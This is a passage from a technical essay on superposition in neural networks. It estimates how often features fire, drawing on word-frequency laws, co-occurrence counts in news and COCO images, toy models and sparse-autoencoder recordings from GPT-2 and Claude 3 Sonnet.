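*F*(*r*) = 0.0922 × 7,873^0.77/*r*^1.77 beyond it

| Rank | Original law, per million words | Two-part law, per million words | Two-part law, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,000 | 9,220 | 1 in 108 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 92 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 1 in 7.7 million |

The two-part law also works fairly well on text other than books. The website wordfrequency.info publishes counts from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, which includes speech, blogs and newspapers. It ranks "describe" 614th, with 159,521 occurrences in 993 million words. That is 161 per million, and the formula predicts 150. *Word Frequency List of American English* (Davies and Gardner, 2010), an earlier list based on a smaller version of the corpus, ranks "police" 469th, with at most 215 occurrences per million, and the formula predicts 197.

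By this formula, only nine words each make up more than 1% of text, and none reaches 10%, the usual threshold for a dense latent. Words ranked below about 32,000th each occur less than once per million words. They include more than 99% of the 4.3 million different words that Gerlach and Altmann counted in English books. Together, these rare words still make up about 4% of running text, or about one word in 25.

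Word counts are a poor measure of the load. Each position in a text holds one word, so the firing rates of all words add up to 1, whatever the exponent. A network's activations at that position can also represent the word's grammar, its topic and what came before it, all of which word counts omit.

### More than one exponent

Even the two-part law is an approximation. Gerlach and Altmann's statistical tests rejected all seven formulas as exact descriptions, because tests on a database that large can detect very small deviations. The rank at which the curve steepens also varies by language, from about 8,000 in English and French to 20,000 in German and 62,000 in Russian. Gerlach and Altmann attribute the higher ranks partly to inflection, because they counted each form of a word separately.

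Researchers disagree about what the break means. Gerlach and Altmann explain it with a model in which the words before the break form a limited core vocabulary. *Rank diversity of languages* (2015) objects that the core of a language has only 1,500 to 3,000 words, judging by basic vocabularies for foreigners and by pidgin and creole languages. *Zipf's law in 50 languages* (2018) found three segments in every language it examined, with boundaries near ranks 200 and 2,000 to 3,000. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (De Giuli, 2026) again summarizes the curve as two regimes, with an exponent closer to 2 after the break. They agree on the important point for superposition, which is that the curve gets steeper towards the rare end, so the rarest words are rarer than the original law predicts.

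Studies that fit one exponent to a whole dataset get a wide range of values. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, report 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText, two common language-modeling datasets. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports 1.624 for 1.25 billion words of Pashto, compared with typical English values of 1.0 to 1.2, and attributes the difference to Pashto's many inflected forms. The choice of ranks could also explain part of the difference, because most of the 6.3 million entries in the Pashto vocabulary are far beyond any break in the curve, where the English exponent is 1.77.

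The exponent can fall because rare words disappear, as well as because they become more common. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) measured an exponent of 1.08 in human text. After ten generations of text written by language models, the exponent had fallen to 0.82 for one model and 0.86 for another. The number of different words in use had also fallen by about half, and the curve was flatter because many of the rare words had disappeared.

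Language models read tokens instead of whole words. A common way to create tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, found that token frequencies move closer to Zipf's law as the number of merges grows. But the vocabulary is limited, so a rare word is usually split into several more common tokens. If Enoch and Dohmatob's fit for OpenWebText held for all 50,257 vocabulary entries, even the rarest would appear about 2.4 times per million tokens. The features that Elhage and colleagues guessed to be rarer than one in a million would therefore mostly be things that a sequence of tokens refers to, such as a person, rather than single tokens.

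### Pizza and Martin Luther King

Everyday food words make up a small share of all words but can appear in many documents. A word list described on Ecosyste.ms gives 3,148 occurrences of "chicken" in 51 million words of American film and television subtitles, or about 62 per million. The subtitles come from 8,388 files, so "chicken" appears 0.38 times per file on average, and at most 38% of the files can contain it. The true share is surely lower, because some files will repeat the word.

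"Chicken" is only a stand-in for "pizza", but "pizza" would have to be about 160 times as common as "chicken" to make up even 1% of the words.

The full name "Martin Luther King" can't occur more often than its least common word. The name is almost certainly rarer than "describe", which would put it below 0.02% of words. The count also depends on which references to him are included. Searching for the full name misses "Dr. King", "MLK" and "he", while searching for "King" also finds monarchs and chess pieces.

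### From words to subjects

A feature for pizza should respond to the concept, whose frequency can differ from the word's. Someone who orders "a large pepperoni with extra cheese" is talking about pizza without using the word. Conversely, "chicken" can mean a bird, a kind of meat or a coward, so its 62 occurrences per million cover several concepts.

A document can also discuss a subject for many words while naming it only a few times. Suppose every document is 400 words long, and one in 5,000 is a pizzeria review that uses the word "pizza" four times. These reviews then contribute 2 uses of "pizza" per million words. A feature for the subject that stays active throughout each review fires on 200 words per million, which is a hundred times as often but still only 0.02% of the text.

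*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) ranks 65,026 scholarly concepts from the research catalog OpenAlex by frequency and finds an exponent of 1.23. The exponent rises from about 1 among broad fields to between 3 and 4 among niche topics, so concepts, like words, become rare faster towards the end of the list.

A clause describing music has no characteristic word at all, so something has to read the text to recognize it. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, trained small classifiers to imitate a large language model's judgments about web pages, then used them to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Each page got one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They also examined how the mix changed when a filter called FineWeb-Edu selected the pages it rated most educational:

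| Topic | Share of corpus | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% |
| Food and dining | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These subjects are far more common than any word for something specific, but they are very broad. Food and dining includes recipes, groceries, drinks and restaurants, so pages mainly about pizza must be a small part of the 3.6%. Music shares its 8.1% with films, television, celebrities, humor and nightlife. Each page has only one topic, so a description of a song in a political memoir doesn't count towards music. The shares therefore limit how many pages can be about a subject, but not how many passages can mention it.

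How common a topic appears also depends largely on the number of categories. Wettig and colleagues wanted every category to be reasonably common in the corpus, so they merged the less frequent ones. With 24 categories, the average share has to be 4.2%. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 24 trillion tokens of web data with library-style subject codes at three levels, which have up to 10, 100 and 1,000 codes. If every document had one code and all the codes were in use, the average share would fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, regardless of what the documents were about.

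The number of documents per website has a long tail that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of categories. In the 200-billion-token corpus, about 18,500 websites had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer.

How often a topic occurs depends on what the people who assemble the corpus decide to keep. The educational filter made science and technology almost four times as common and cut sports by about four fifths. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) applied the same family of topic labels to a different filtered corpus and found 10.2% for home and hobbies, against 5.9% in Wettig and colleagues' corpus. A feature for home improvement could therefore fire about 1.7 times as often in one model's training data as in another's.

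### Grammar, language and format

Other features of text are common however the corpus is filtered. Every word has a part of speech, and traditional English grammar has only eight. They average 12.5% of words each, so at least one must be above the 10% threshold for dense latents. A feature for articles would have to fire on more than 7% of words, because "the" alone makes up that much of the text. By the two-part law, the 100 most common words make up nearly half of all text.

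Features for position in a sentence are also common. If sentences average 20 words, 5% of words come first in their sentence. A feature for the second half of a sentence would fire on about half of all words. In a corpus of English text, a feature for "is in English" fires on almost every word. In the earlier example of a corpus that is 2% French, the feature for French is much less common, but it still fires thousands of times as often as a feature for a rare word.

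A network that tracks quotations needs a feature that stays active from the opening quotation mark to the closing one. News articles make up 9% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labeled. If a fifth of the words in those articles are quoted, quotations in news alone would cover 1.8% of the corpus. Novels, interviews and forum posts would add more.

Some formats are also common. Wettig and colleagues labeled 22.9% of the corpus as personal blogs and 11.5% as product pages. A feature that recognized either format and stayed active for the whole page would be dense. Other formats are much rarer, such as legal notices (0.6%) and FAQ pages (0.4%). The small figures are less certain, because the format classifier's labels differed from the large model's on about 8% of the pages that the large model labeled with high confidence.

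So the claim that a typical feature is absent from most tokens holds for specific content, such as particular words, people and narrow subjects, but not for much of grammar or the most common formats. Most features can still be rare, because names and subjects far outnumber these common features. But the common ones add to the number of features present at nearly every token. For example, a single word can be a noun, in English, in the second half of its sentence and on a personal blog. By the earlier arithmetic, features like these gain the least from sharing space.

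### How models handle rare words

The difference between grammar and specific content also appears in how well language models handle rare words. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and the same sentence with "these". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They generated 67,000 pairs at each of three levels of word frequency. The common words occur about 3 to 316 times per million words, and the rarest occur once per 6 million to 63 million words.

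All seven base models, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, assigned the sentences steadily lower probabilities as the words became rarer. But accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones. The models could usually still apply a general rule, such as matching "this" with a singular noun, to words that seldom appeared in their training data.

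They did much worse when the answer depended on a fact about the rare word itself. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical, but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. On one set of passive sentences like these, average accuracy fell from about 80% to 66%. But accuracy rose by 9 points on one test of subject-verb agreement, perhaps because the rare words gave fewer misleading cues.

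Some of the decline comes from the test itself. White and Arase asked three native English speakers to judge 720 pairs, including some from eight kinds of sentence on which the models had declined. On those eight kinds, the speakers also made more mistakes with the rarest words and were twice as likely to say they couldn't decide. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, the models' average decline on a yes-or-no version of the test shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2.

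*Predictable Confabulations* reports that language models' recall of facts also scales with model size and topic frequency. As with rare concepts in image models, a lack of training examples could explain both results without any interference between features. White and Arase also took their frequencies from a general word list, not from each model's training data.

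## Co-occurrence counts: how often rare features appear together

Pizzas and dining tables could both be rare and still interfere constantly if a network stored them in overlapping directions, because they so often appear in the same place. Two features that each fire on a fraction *p* of units coincide on *p*² of them only if they are independent. To see how far a real pair departs from this, one can divide its observed rate of co-occurrence by the expected rate:

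ratio = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio is 1 for independent features and 0 for features that never occur together. It also equals the frequency of B among units that contain A, divided by the frequency of B overall.

Rare features can depart further from independence than common ones. If A and B each fire on 1% of units, the ratio of their actual co-occurrence rate to the rate expected under independence can be as high as 100. If each fires on 0.01%, it can reach 10,000. But interference depends on the actual rate, which can be low even when the ratio is high. For example, two features that each fire on 1% of units and have a ratio of 10 fire together on one unit in a thousand.

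### The chance of two Noriegas

Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured how strongly words cluster in Associated Press news stories. He split each story in half and counted how often a word from the first half appeared again in the second. Of 78,487 stories from 1990, 638 had "hostages" in both halves, compared with about 17 expected if the word appeared in each half independently.

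The probability *p* that a story mentioned Manuel Noriega, the former ruler of Panama, was about 0.6%. Once a story had mentioned him, the chance of another mention was about 75%. The chance of two mentions was about 0.75*p*, or 0.45%, whereas it would be *p*², or 0.0036%, if mentions were independent. Church's subtitle describes the chance of two Noriegas as closer to *p*/2 than *p*².

His figures for 1990 give these ratios:

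| Word | Share of second halves with the word | Share when the first half has it too | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.06% | 90% | 1,500 |
| Noriega | 0.79% | 71% | 90 |
| hostages | 1.5% | 56% | 37 |
| Kennedy | 1.2% | 27% | 23 |
| except | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3 |
| John | 6.8% | 18% | 2.6 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but "Kennedy" is far more likely to appear again in the same story, because a story that mentions a Kennedy is often about one. Church found that a word's frequency strongly affects the chance of a first mention but hardly affects the chance of a second. He checked his estimates of the second chance by dividing the number of stories that use a word at least twice by the number that use it at least once. The two estimates usually agreed to well within a factor of two.

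If two different features appeared together this often, their rarity would no longer help them share space. In the earlier example of cats and cars stored in one number, there are two errors whenever a cat and a car appear together, so storing both causes fewer errors than ignoring cars only if fewer than half of the cars appear with a cat. Two features that coincide in 75% of their appearances fail this condition, however rare they are.

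But two mentions of Noriega activate the same feature on different tokens, so they don't interfere with each other. Church's data on related words are more relevant. He used the first half of each story as a search query and collected the words in the best-matching stories, excluding any that were in the first half. Among 1991 stories without "peace" in the first half, 2.6% had it in the second. The share was 6.2% when "peace" was one of the collected words and 0.9% when it wasn't. So the word was more than twice as common as average in stories on related subjects, which is a much weaker effect than repetition.

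These counts cover halves of stories, but two features collide only when both are active at the same token. A language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so features for several of a story's subjects can be active at once, but the counts don't measure how often that happens.

### Knives, tables and zebras

For images, *Seeing without Looking* (2020) charts co-occurrence for all 80 COCO categories, but it uses shades of color on a logarithmic scale, so it gives no exact figures for dogs or pizza. *CONCOR* (2026), a test of whether models' answers include objects that aren't in a picture, gives exact figures for a few other pairs in COCO's 2014 validation images. Dividing these figures by the overall shares of images with a dining table (10%) and a person (54%) gives approximate ratios. They are approximate because the overall shares come from counts on Dataset Ninja, which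 cover a larger set of COCO images.

| Images that contain | Also a dining table | Ratio | Also a person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 62% | 6.2 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Book | 20% | 2.0 | 42% | 0.8 |
| Cell phone | 15% | 1.5 | 79% | 1.5 |
| Backpack | 5.4% | 0.5 | 90% | 1.7 |

Knives and tables appear together in about 2.2% of all images, compared with the 0.35% expected if they were independent. People also appear in more than half of the knife images, but only because they appear in more than half of all images. If a network stored "knife" and "person" in overlapping directions, the two features would often interfere even though they are almost exactly independent.

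Unrelated objects appear together less often than they would by chance. Backpacks appear with dining tables half as often as they would if the two were independent. Only one of the 1,410 knife images contains a zebra. If zebras were in just 1% of COCO's images, about 14 of the knife images would contain one by chance.

Pizzas, like knives, probably appear with dining tables more often than they would if the two were independent. Under independence, about 317 of the 3,166 training images with a pizza would also contain a dining table. If tables are as common in pizza images as in knife images, the number is about 1,950. If dogs and pizzas were independent, about 117 of the 118,287 training images (0.1%) would contain both. The real number could be lower, as it is for backpacks and tables, or higher, since dogs and pizzas are both common in homes.

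Objects in the same image can be at different positions. *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022), a collection of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, lists its ten most frequent pairs of categories. In some of these pairs, such as dog and collar, person and shoe, or bed and pillow, the objects occupy nearly the same place. A keyboard and a monitor usually sit side by side. Counting co-occurrences by image therefore overstates collisions much more for keyboards and monitors than for dogs and collars, at least in layers whose neurons respond to small areas.

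COCO's labels are also incomplete, as *CONCOR* acknowledges. If annotators missed tables at random, the ratios would stay the same, because the same share of tables would be missing from images with and without knives. The ratios would be wrong if annotators were more likely to miss a table covered in dishes and cutlery.

### Features that imply or exclude one another

Some features are logically linked, unlike knives and tables, which are only associated. Every poodle is a dog, so a "poodle" feature and a "dog" feature co-occur at the "poodle" feature's firing rate. The ratio of this rate to the rate expected if the features were independent is 1 divided by the share of images with dogs, or about 8 in ImageNet's competition images and 27 in COCO.

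Overlap between such features does most of its harm when only the broader feature is present. Suppose the poodle and dog directions overlap by 0.3. A poodle raises the dog reading from 1 to 1.3, which does little harm because a dog is present anyway. A beagle raises the poodle reading from 0 to 0.3, a false signal that a later layer has to filter out.

Other features exclude one another. A token can't be both "pizza" and "hostages", although a document can contain both. Features that never occur together can be packed very tightly. For example, twelve on/off features fit in two dimensions if at most one is active at a time and their directions are evenly spaced around a circle. Neighboring directions are 30 degrees apart and overlap by 0.87. A bias of −0.87 brings every absent feature's reading down to 0 and leaves the present one at 0.13, which a later layer can scale up. This small margin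 is a weakness, because any other noise larger than 0.13 can produce a false reading.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built both relationships into the trees in their synthetic data, where a feature fires only when its parent does and never with a sibling. Each of the 128 trees has 85 features on four levels, with four children for every feature above the lowest level. At most four features in a tree can be active at once, one per level. Of the 3,570 possible pairs in a tree, 228 pair a feature with one of its ancestors, and both fire whenever the more specific one does. The other 94% of pairs can never fire together. If natural concepts had a similar structure, an average ratio would describe almost every pair poorly. The trees are a design choice, though, and real categories overlap much more, as when a dog is a poodle, a puppy and a pet at once.

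### Toy models with related features

Elhage and colleagues tested how their ReLU model handles related features by changing its data. In a correlated set, all the features switch on and off together, but their values when on are independent. In an anti-correlated set, only one feature can be on at a time.

"Toy Models of Superposition" starts with models that represent four features in two dimensions, where the features form either two correlated pairs or two anti-correlated pairs. The models put the members of a correlated pair at right angles, so features that always appear together don't interfere. They put the members of an anti-correlated pair in opposite directions, where a ReLU removes the interference.

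Three correlated pairs are too many for this arrangement in two dimensions. The models placed the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. Neighboring features still interfere, but each one adds to the reading of a partner that is also present. If the partners were opposite, they would cancel out whenever they appeared together, like the cat and the car.

A larger model stored two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. It represented the features in each set along ten nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a local almost-orthogonal basis. If real networks did the same, researchers could study a model's activations on one narrow kind of input almost as if there were no superposition.

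The model merged more features when they were more common. In another run with three correlated pairs, it kept all six features separate only when they fired on less than about 5% of inputs. Between about 5% and 15%, it merged one pair into a single direction representing their sum, and above about 25% it merged all three pairs. A merged direction shows that both features are present but loses the difference between their values. These thresholds are for six features in two dimensions and would probably change with more dimensions.

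### When overlap helps

Overlap between related features can also be useful. Suppose the words "Beatles", "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, and a network stores all three as the same vector, with a squared length of ⅓. Each word then contributes ⅓ to the reading of all three. When they appear together, every reading is exactly 1, so the network has represented three features in one dimension. If "Lennon" appears alone, all three readings are ⅓, so the reading for "Lennon" is too low and the other two are false signals.

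*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found a less extreme version of this in real text. The researchers recorded which of 10,000 of the most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the 2022 ReLU model to compress and rebuild these lists. The model explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and the band members' surnames in normal text, but almost none when it received each word alone. In 81% of the test blocks that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the model's reconstruction of it. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal for it.

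The months showed the same effect. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and the model arranged the twelve months in a circle that followed these correlations. "Christmas" lay close to "December", so each helped in recovering the other. A linear decoder explained 98% of the months' variance, although none of their directions were at right angles. The earlier result that a linear network gains nothing from superposition assumes uncorrelated features, so it doesn't apply here.

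The model relied on this kind of overlap most when it had few dimensions. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favors this overlap because it allows smaller weights. The standard arrangement needs directions with a length of about 1, so their total squared length is roughly the number of stored features, while an arrangement that relies fully on correlations needs a total of only *m*, the number of dimensions. Language models are usually trained with weight decay too, which makes the result more relevant to them. But the experiment probably exaggerates how much overlap would help at a single token, because a block of 20 lines contains many words that never occur at the same token, and the model only had to copy its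 input.

Vision models also use one object as evidence for another. In *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, Nemes and Jordan (2018) painted all the objects of one category gray in COCO images and measured how well two detectors found each category. Graying out the dining tables reduced one detector's accuracy on knives to 77% of its original value, while graying out the knives themselves reduced it to 81%, perhaps because a gray knife-shaped patch on a table still looks like a knife. Such dependence was not typical. For nine of the ten categories that this detector found most accurately, including zebras and buses, graying out any other category changed accuracy by less than 3%.

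Relying on context leads to errors when the usual companion is absent. *CONCOR* asked a vision-language model to pick the one object out of five that was visible in a picture. Its accuracy was 70.6% when the wrong options were random and 58.2% when they were objects that often accompany those in the picture. Interference between overlapping features could cause such errors, but so could a learned expectation that knives come with tables, which a model can have regardless of how it stores the two features.

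### Whether networks keep related features apart

Defenders of superposition can reply to all these failures of independence that features don't overlap at random in a network. The network can give separate directions to features that often occur together and let unrelated ones overlap.

The arithmetic supports this reply. If every unit had a load of exactly 100, it would have 4,950 coinciding pairs whichever features were active, close to the 5,000 expected from many independent rare features. Related features that co-occur more often than chance would have to be balanced by pairs that co-occur less often than chance, such as backpacks and tables. A network can put its largest overlaps on these less frequent pairs.

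This balance fails if the load varies. If half of all units had 200 active features and the rest had none, the average load would still be 100, but the average number of coinciding pairs would be 9,950. Photographs have both quiet and busy regions, which suggests that real loads vary. In a busy region, a network may have too many active features to distinguish them all.

The best evidence that training finds such arrangements comes from the toy models, especially the run with two sets of ten features. InceptionV1, a real network, spreads a car feature over dog neurons, which fits the same pattern if cars and dogs seldom appear at the same position. This is only one example, and ImageNet's many dog breeds might explain it just as well, since they give the network more dog neurons for other features to share.

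Other evidence from real models points the other way. Bricken and colleagues found that the directions of related latents in a language model tend to cluster instead of spreading as far apart as possible. These clusters resemble those in the Wikipedia experiment, where overlap between related words helped. The two accounts are compatible, since the toy models also placed correlated features side by side when they ran out of room. But they imply different kinds of interference. If related features overlap, a network should mostly make false detections of things that could plausibly be present, such as a knife on an empty table. If unrelated features overlap, it should also falsely detect things that are unlikely to be there, such as a zebra.

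A cluster's shape alone doesn't show which account is right. Language models also arrange the months in a circle, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* points out that networks trained to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock, form circles even when no two numbers in the data are correlated, and use them to do the calculation. Researchers therefore have to check that an arrangement follows the co-occurrence rates before attributing it to co-occurrence.

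Counting which latents of a sparse autoencoder fire together can miss co-occurring features, because autoencoders tend to hide co-occurrence between general and specific features. When a poodle appears, an autoencoder can activate one latent for "dog" and another for "poodle", or a single latent whose direction combines the two. If the two directions are perpendicular and each have strength 1, using the single latent reduces the total activation that is penalized from 2 to 1.41. The "dog" latent may then not fire on poodles even though the model represents both features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention this problem, known as feature absorption, as a reason for including hierarchies in their data.

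Features that are common everywhere are also harder to give separate directions. A network can let "knife" overlap with "zebra" but not with "table", because knives rarely appear with zebras. But "person" appears with nearly every kind of object. In text, the same is true of a feature for nouns or for English. Such a feature would often interfere with almost any feature that shared its direction, so it needs a dimension largely to itself.

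## Recordings from trained models: how often learned features fire

Counts of words and objects cover only what people can name and label. Researchers measure how often a network's learned features fire by running the network on a large sample of data, as they did with InceptionV1's curve detectors. Many now record the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. They call a latent's firing rate its density, and they usually count any value above zero as firing.

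### Two clusters of firing rates

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent from their one-layer language model fired. In one dictionary, the latents formed two clusters, one centered near one token in 100,000, which they call the "high density cluster", and the other near one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the high density cluster had a clear meaning, and almost none in the rarer cluster did. Bricken and colleagues think the rarer cluster is a side effect of training the autoencoder. In the dictionary they studied most closely, 292 of the 4,096 latents fired on less than one example in a million, and another 168 never fired in 100 million examples.

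Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, repeated the experiment on a different one-layer model and found a much larger cluster of rare latents. About 60% of his 16,384 latents fired on less than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had almost the same encoder direction, so they tended to fire on the same inputs. On one input, 95% of them fired, which is more than 9,000 latents at once in a layer of 2,048 neurons. So even in a real model, a low firing rate for each latent does not guarantee that few latents fire at once.

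A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these latents were slowly dying. The size penalty makes a useless latent fire less often, but training adjusts its encoder only when it fires, so the decline slows as the latent gets rarer. All dying latents would drift towards whichever direction fires least, which could explain why Nanda found the same direction again when he trained a second autoencoder from a different random start. If this is right, the firing rates of these latents depend on when training stopped, not on how rare anything in the text is.

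Removing latents that rarely fire can also remove real features. During training, Nanda reset every latent that fired on less than one token in 100,000, and he acknowledges that this would stop the autoencoder from learning real features that fire that rarely. His dictionary therefore couldn't be used to look for the one-in-a-million features that Elhage and colleagues had guessed at.

### Arabic script, a scientific journal and pizza

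For a few latents, researchers can compare the firing rate with an independent count of the property the latent seems to detect. Arabic script is easy to count because it has its own character codes. Bricken and colleagues found that it makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent fires. This share rises with the latent's activation, from 25% of the tokens on which it barely fires to 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

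These figures imply that the latent fires on at most about 0.16% of all tokens (0.13%/0.81), slightly above the rate of Arabic tokens themselves. It would reach that rate only if it fired on every Arabic token. The true rate is lower, because the latent misses some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fires.

No single neuron in the model detects Arabic. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the Arabic feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues note that languages are natural candidates for sharing neurons because they are almost mutually exclusive. Like the car and dog features in InceptionV1, the language features seem to share neurons because they seldom occur together.

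Another of their latents fires on the abbreviated name of the journal PLOS ONE in citations and is active on 0.02% of tokens overall. The model's training data, the Pile, contain many scientific papers, so the latent would fire much less often on ordinary web text.

A latent for pizza is about equally common in web text. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes recordings from sparse autoencoders, lists one from a dictionary of 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. It promotes "dough", "crust", "oven" and "Hut" as the next token. Its density is 0.016%, which means it fires on about one token in 6,250. Neuronpedia's sample for this dictionary has about 3.1 million tokens, so the latent fired about 500 times.

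The latent may respond to more than pizza. GPT-3.5, an older language model, labeled it "references to food and related items, particularly pizza". The latent fires on 160 tokens per million, about 2.6 times as often as the word "chicken" appears in film and television subtitles.

By the earlier arithmetic, the pizza latent's firing rate of 0.016% is easily low enough for it to share space. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the dictionary has 32 latents per dimension, and features can share comfortably if they fire well under 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. The pizza latent's rate is about 200 times lower than that. The layer would have to store about 4.8 million features before each feature's share of a dimension fell to 0.016%.

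### Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three much larger dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial language model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the firing rates below are averages over the rest:

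| Latents in dictionary | Latents that fired | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | below 0.03% |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | below 0.011% |
| 34 million | 12 million | below 0.0025% |

The falling averages are weak evidence about how rare the model's features are, because the average firing rate is the load divided by the number of latents. If the load stays below 300, adding latents is bound to lower the average.

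Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts get a latent of their own. They chose 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each name, they gave the model a short phrase ending in that name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote a description of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data.

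Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and very rare ones seldom did. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that fired. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens. The pattern was similar across all four categories, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once Templeton and colleagues adjusted for the number of latents that fired. They infer that a dictionary would need about a billion working latents to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. If the same rule holds for GPT-2, a dictionary with about 6,000 working latents would have an even chance of including one for pizza.

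Elhage and colleagues guessed that some features of language models are rarer than one token in a million. The largest dictionary supports this guess, because it has latents for concepts whose names appear less often than that. However, the latents may fire more often than the names appear. Latents for famous people, for example, also fire on descriptions of the person and on relevant history.

A model can have a concept even if the autoencoder has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The model might represent a borough by combining broader features, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. It might also have a feature for the borough that was too rare in the autoencoder's training data for the autoencoder to learn.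 That data closely resembled the model's own training data, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of a concept's rarity in the two datasets. In the synthetic data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where all the features are known to exist, very rare ones were also hard for autoencoders to learn.

Dictionaries that find common features first give a biased sample of firing rates, because the features they miss are mostly rarer than the ones they find. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, in which case the millionth latent would represent a concept ten times as rare as the hundred-thousandth. But Zipf's law probably doesn't describe every latent. If the *n*th most common latent fired on 1/*n* of tokens, 12 million latents would have an average load of only about 17 active latents per token. If the real load was near the limit of 300, most of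 it must come from latents that fire more often than this formula predicts.

### Splitting common features into rare ones

Larger dictionaries also contain rarer latents because they divide concepts more finely. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. The latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries seem to be new instead, with no counterpart in the same region of the smallest. Only new latents like these represent concepts that the smaller dictionary missed.

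Even a very common feature can look rare when a dictionary splits it across many latents. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. If "the" makes up 7% of tokens, a single latent for it would fire on 7% of them, but a hundred latents that divide it evenly would each fire on 0.07%.

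Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder's size penalty may encourage splitting, but they suspect that some of it reflects the model itself. After "the" in a physics text, the next word is likely to be a noun from physics. A model with separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects on the prediction, while a combined feature allows a sharper prediction.

According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a growing dictionary recovers features in order of prevalence and keeps the ones it has already found. A large enough dictionary would then contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. If so, the firing rates of common latents should stabilize as dictionaries grow, and researchers could treat those rates as properties of the model. If latents instead split indefinitely, their firing rates also depend on the size of the dictionary.

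### Sixteen latents per patch, three thousand per image

Two dictionaries from 2025 and 2026, newer than those for GPT-2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, come from models that process images. In *Visual Words Meet BM25*, Han, Park and Seo (2026) built an image search engine by training an autoencoder with 18,432 latents on SigLIP2, an image model. SigLIP2 divides each image into 729 patches, and the autoencoder keeps only the 16 strongest latents on each patch, so the average latent fires on 0.09% of patches.

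About 3,133 different latents, or 17% of the dictionary, fire on at least one patch of an image. The average firing rate is therefore about 200 times higher per image than per patch. An image has 11,664 firings (16 on each of 729 patches), so each latent that appears fires on 3.7 patches on average. If every patch had a random set of 16 latents, about 8,600 different latents would appear in each image. The real number is much lower, probably because many patches in an image show similar things and because some latents are more common than others.

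Han and colleagues also measured how often each latent appears in seven collections of photographs, which show birds, cars, aircraft, pets, flowers, textures and food. The frequencies roughly followed a power law, with exponents between 1.20 and 2.32. Only 0.25% to 1.83% of the active latents appeared in more than half of the images.

But these figures come from filtered data, in which Han and colleagues kept only the 16 latents with the highest total activation in each image. The filter guarantees part of the result, because with 16 latents per image, at most 31 can appear in more than half of the images. Those 31 would be at most about 6% of the latents in any of the seven collections, which had between 527 and 3,240 active latents after filtering. Before filtering, an average image had about 3,133 active latents, so far more could have appeared in over half of the images.

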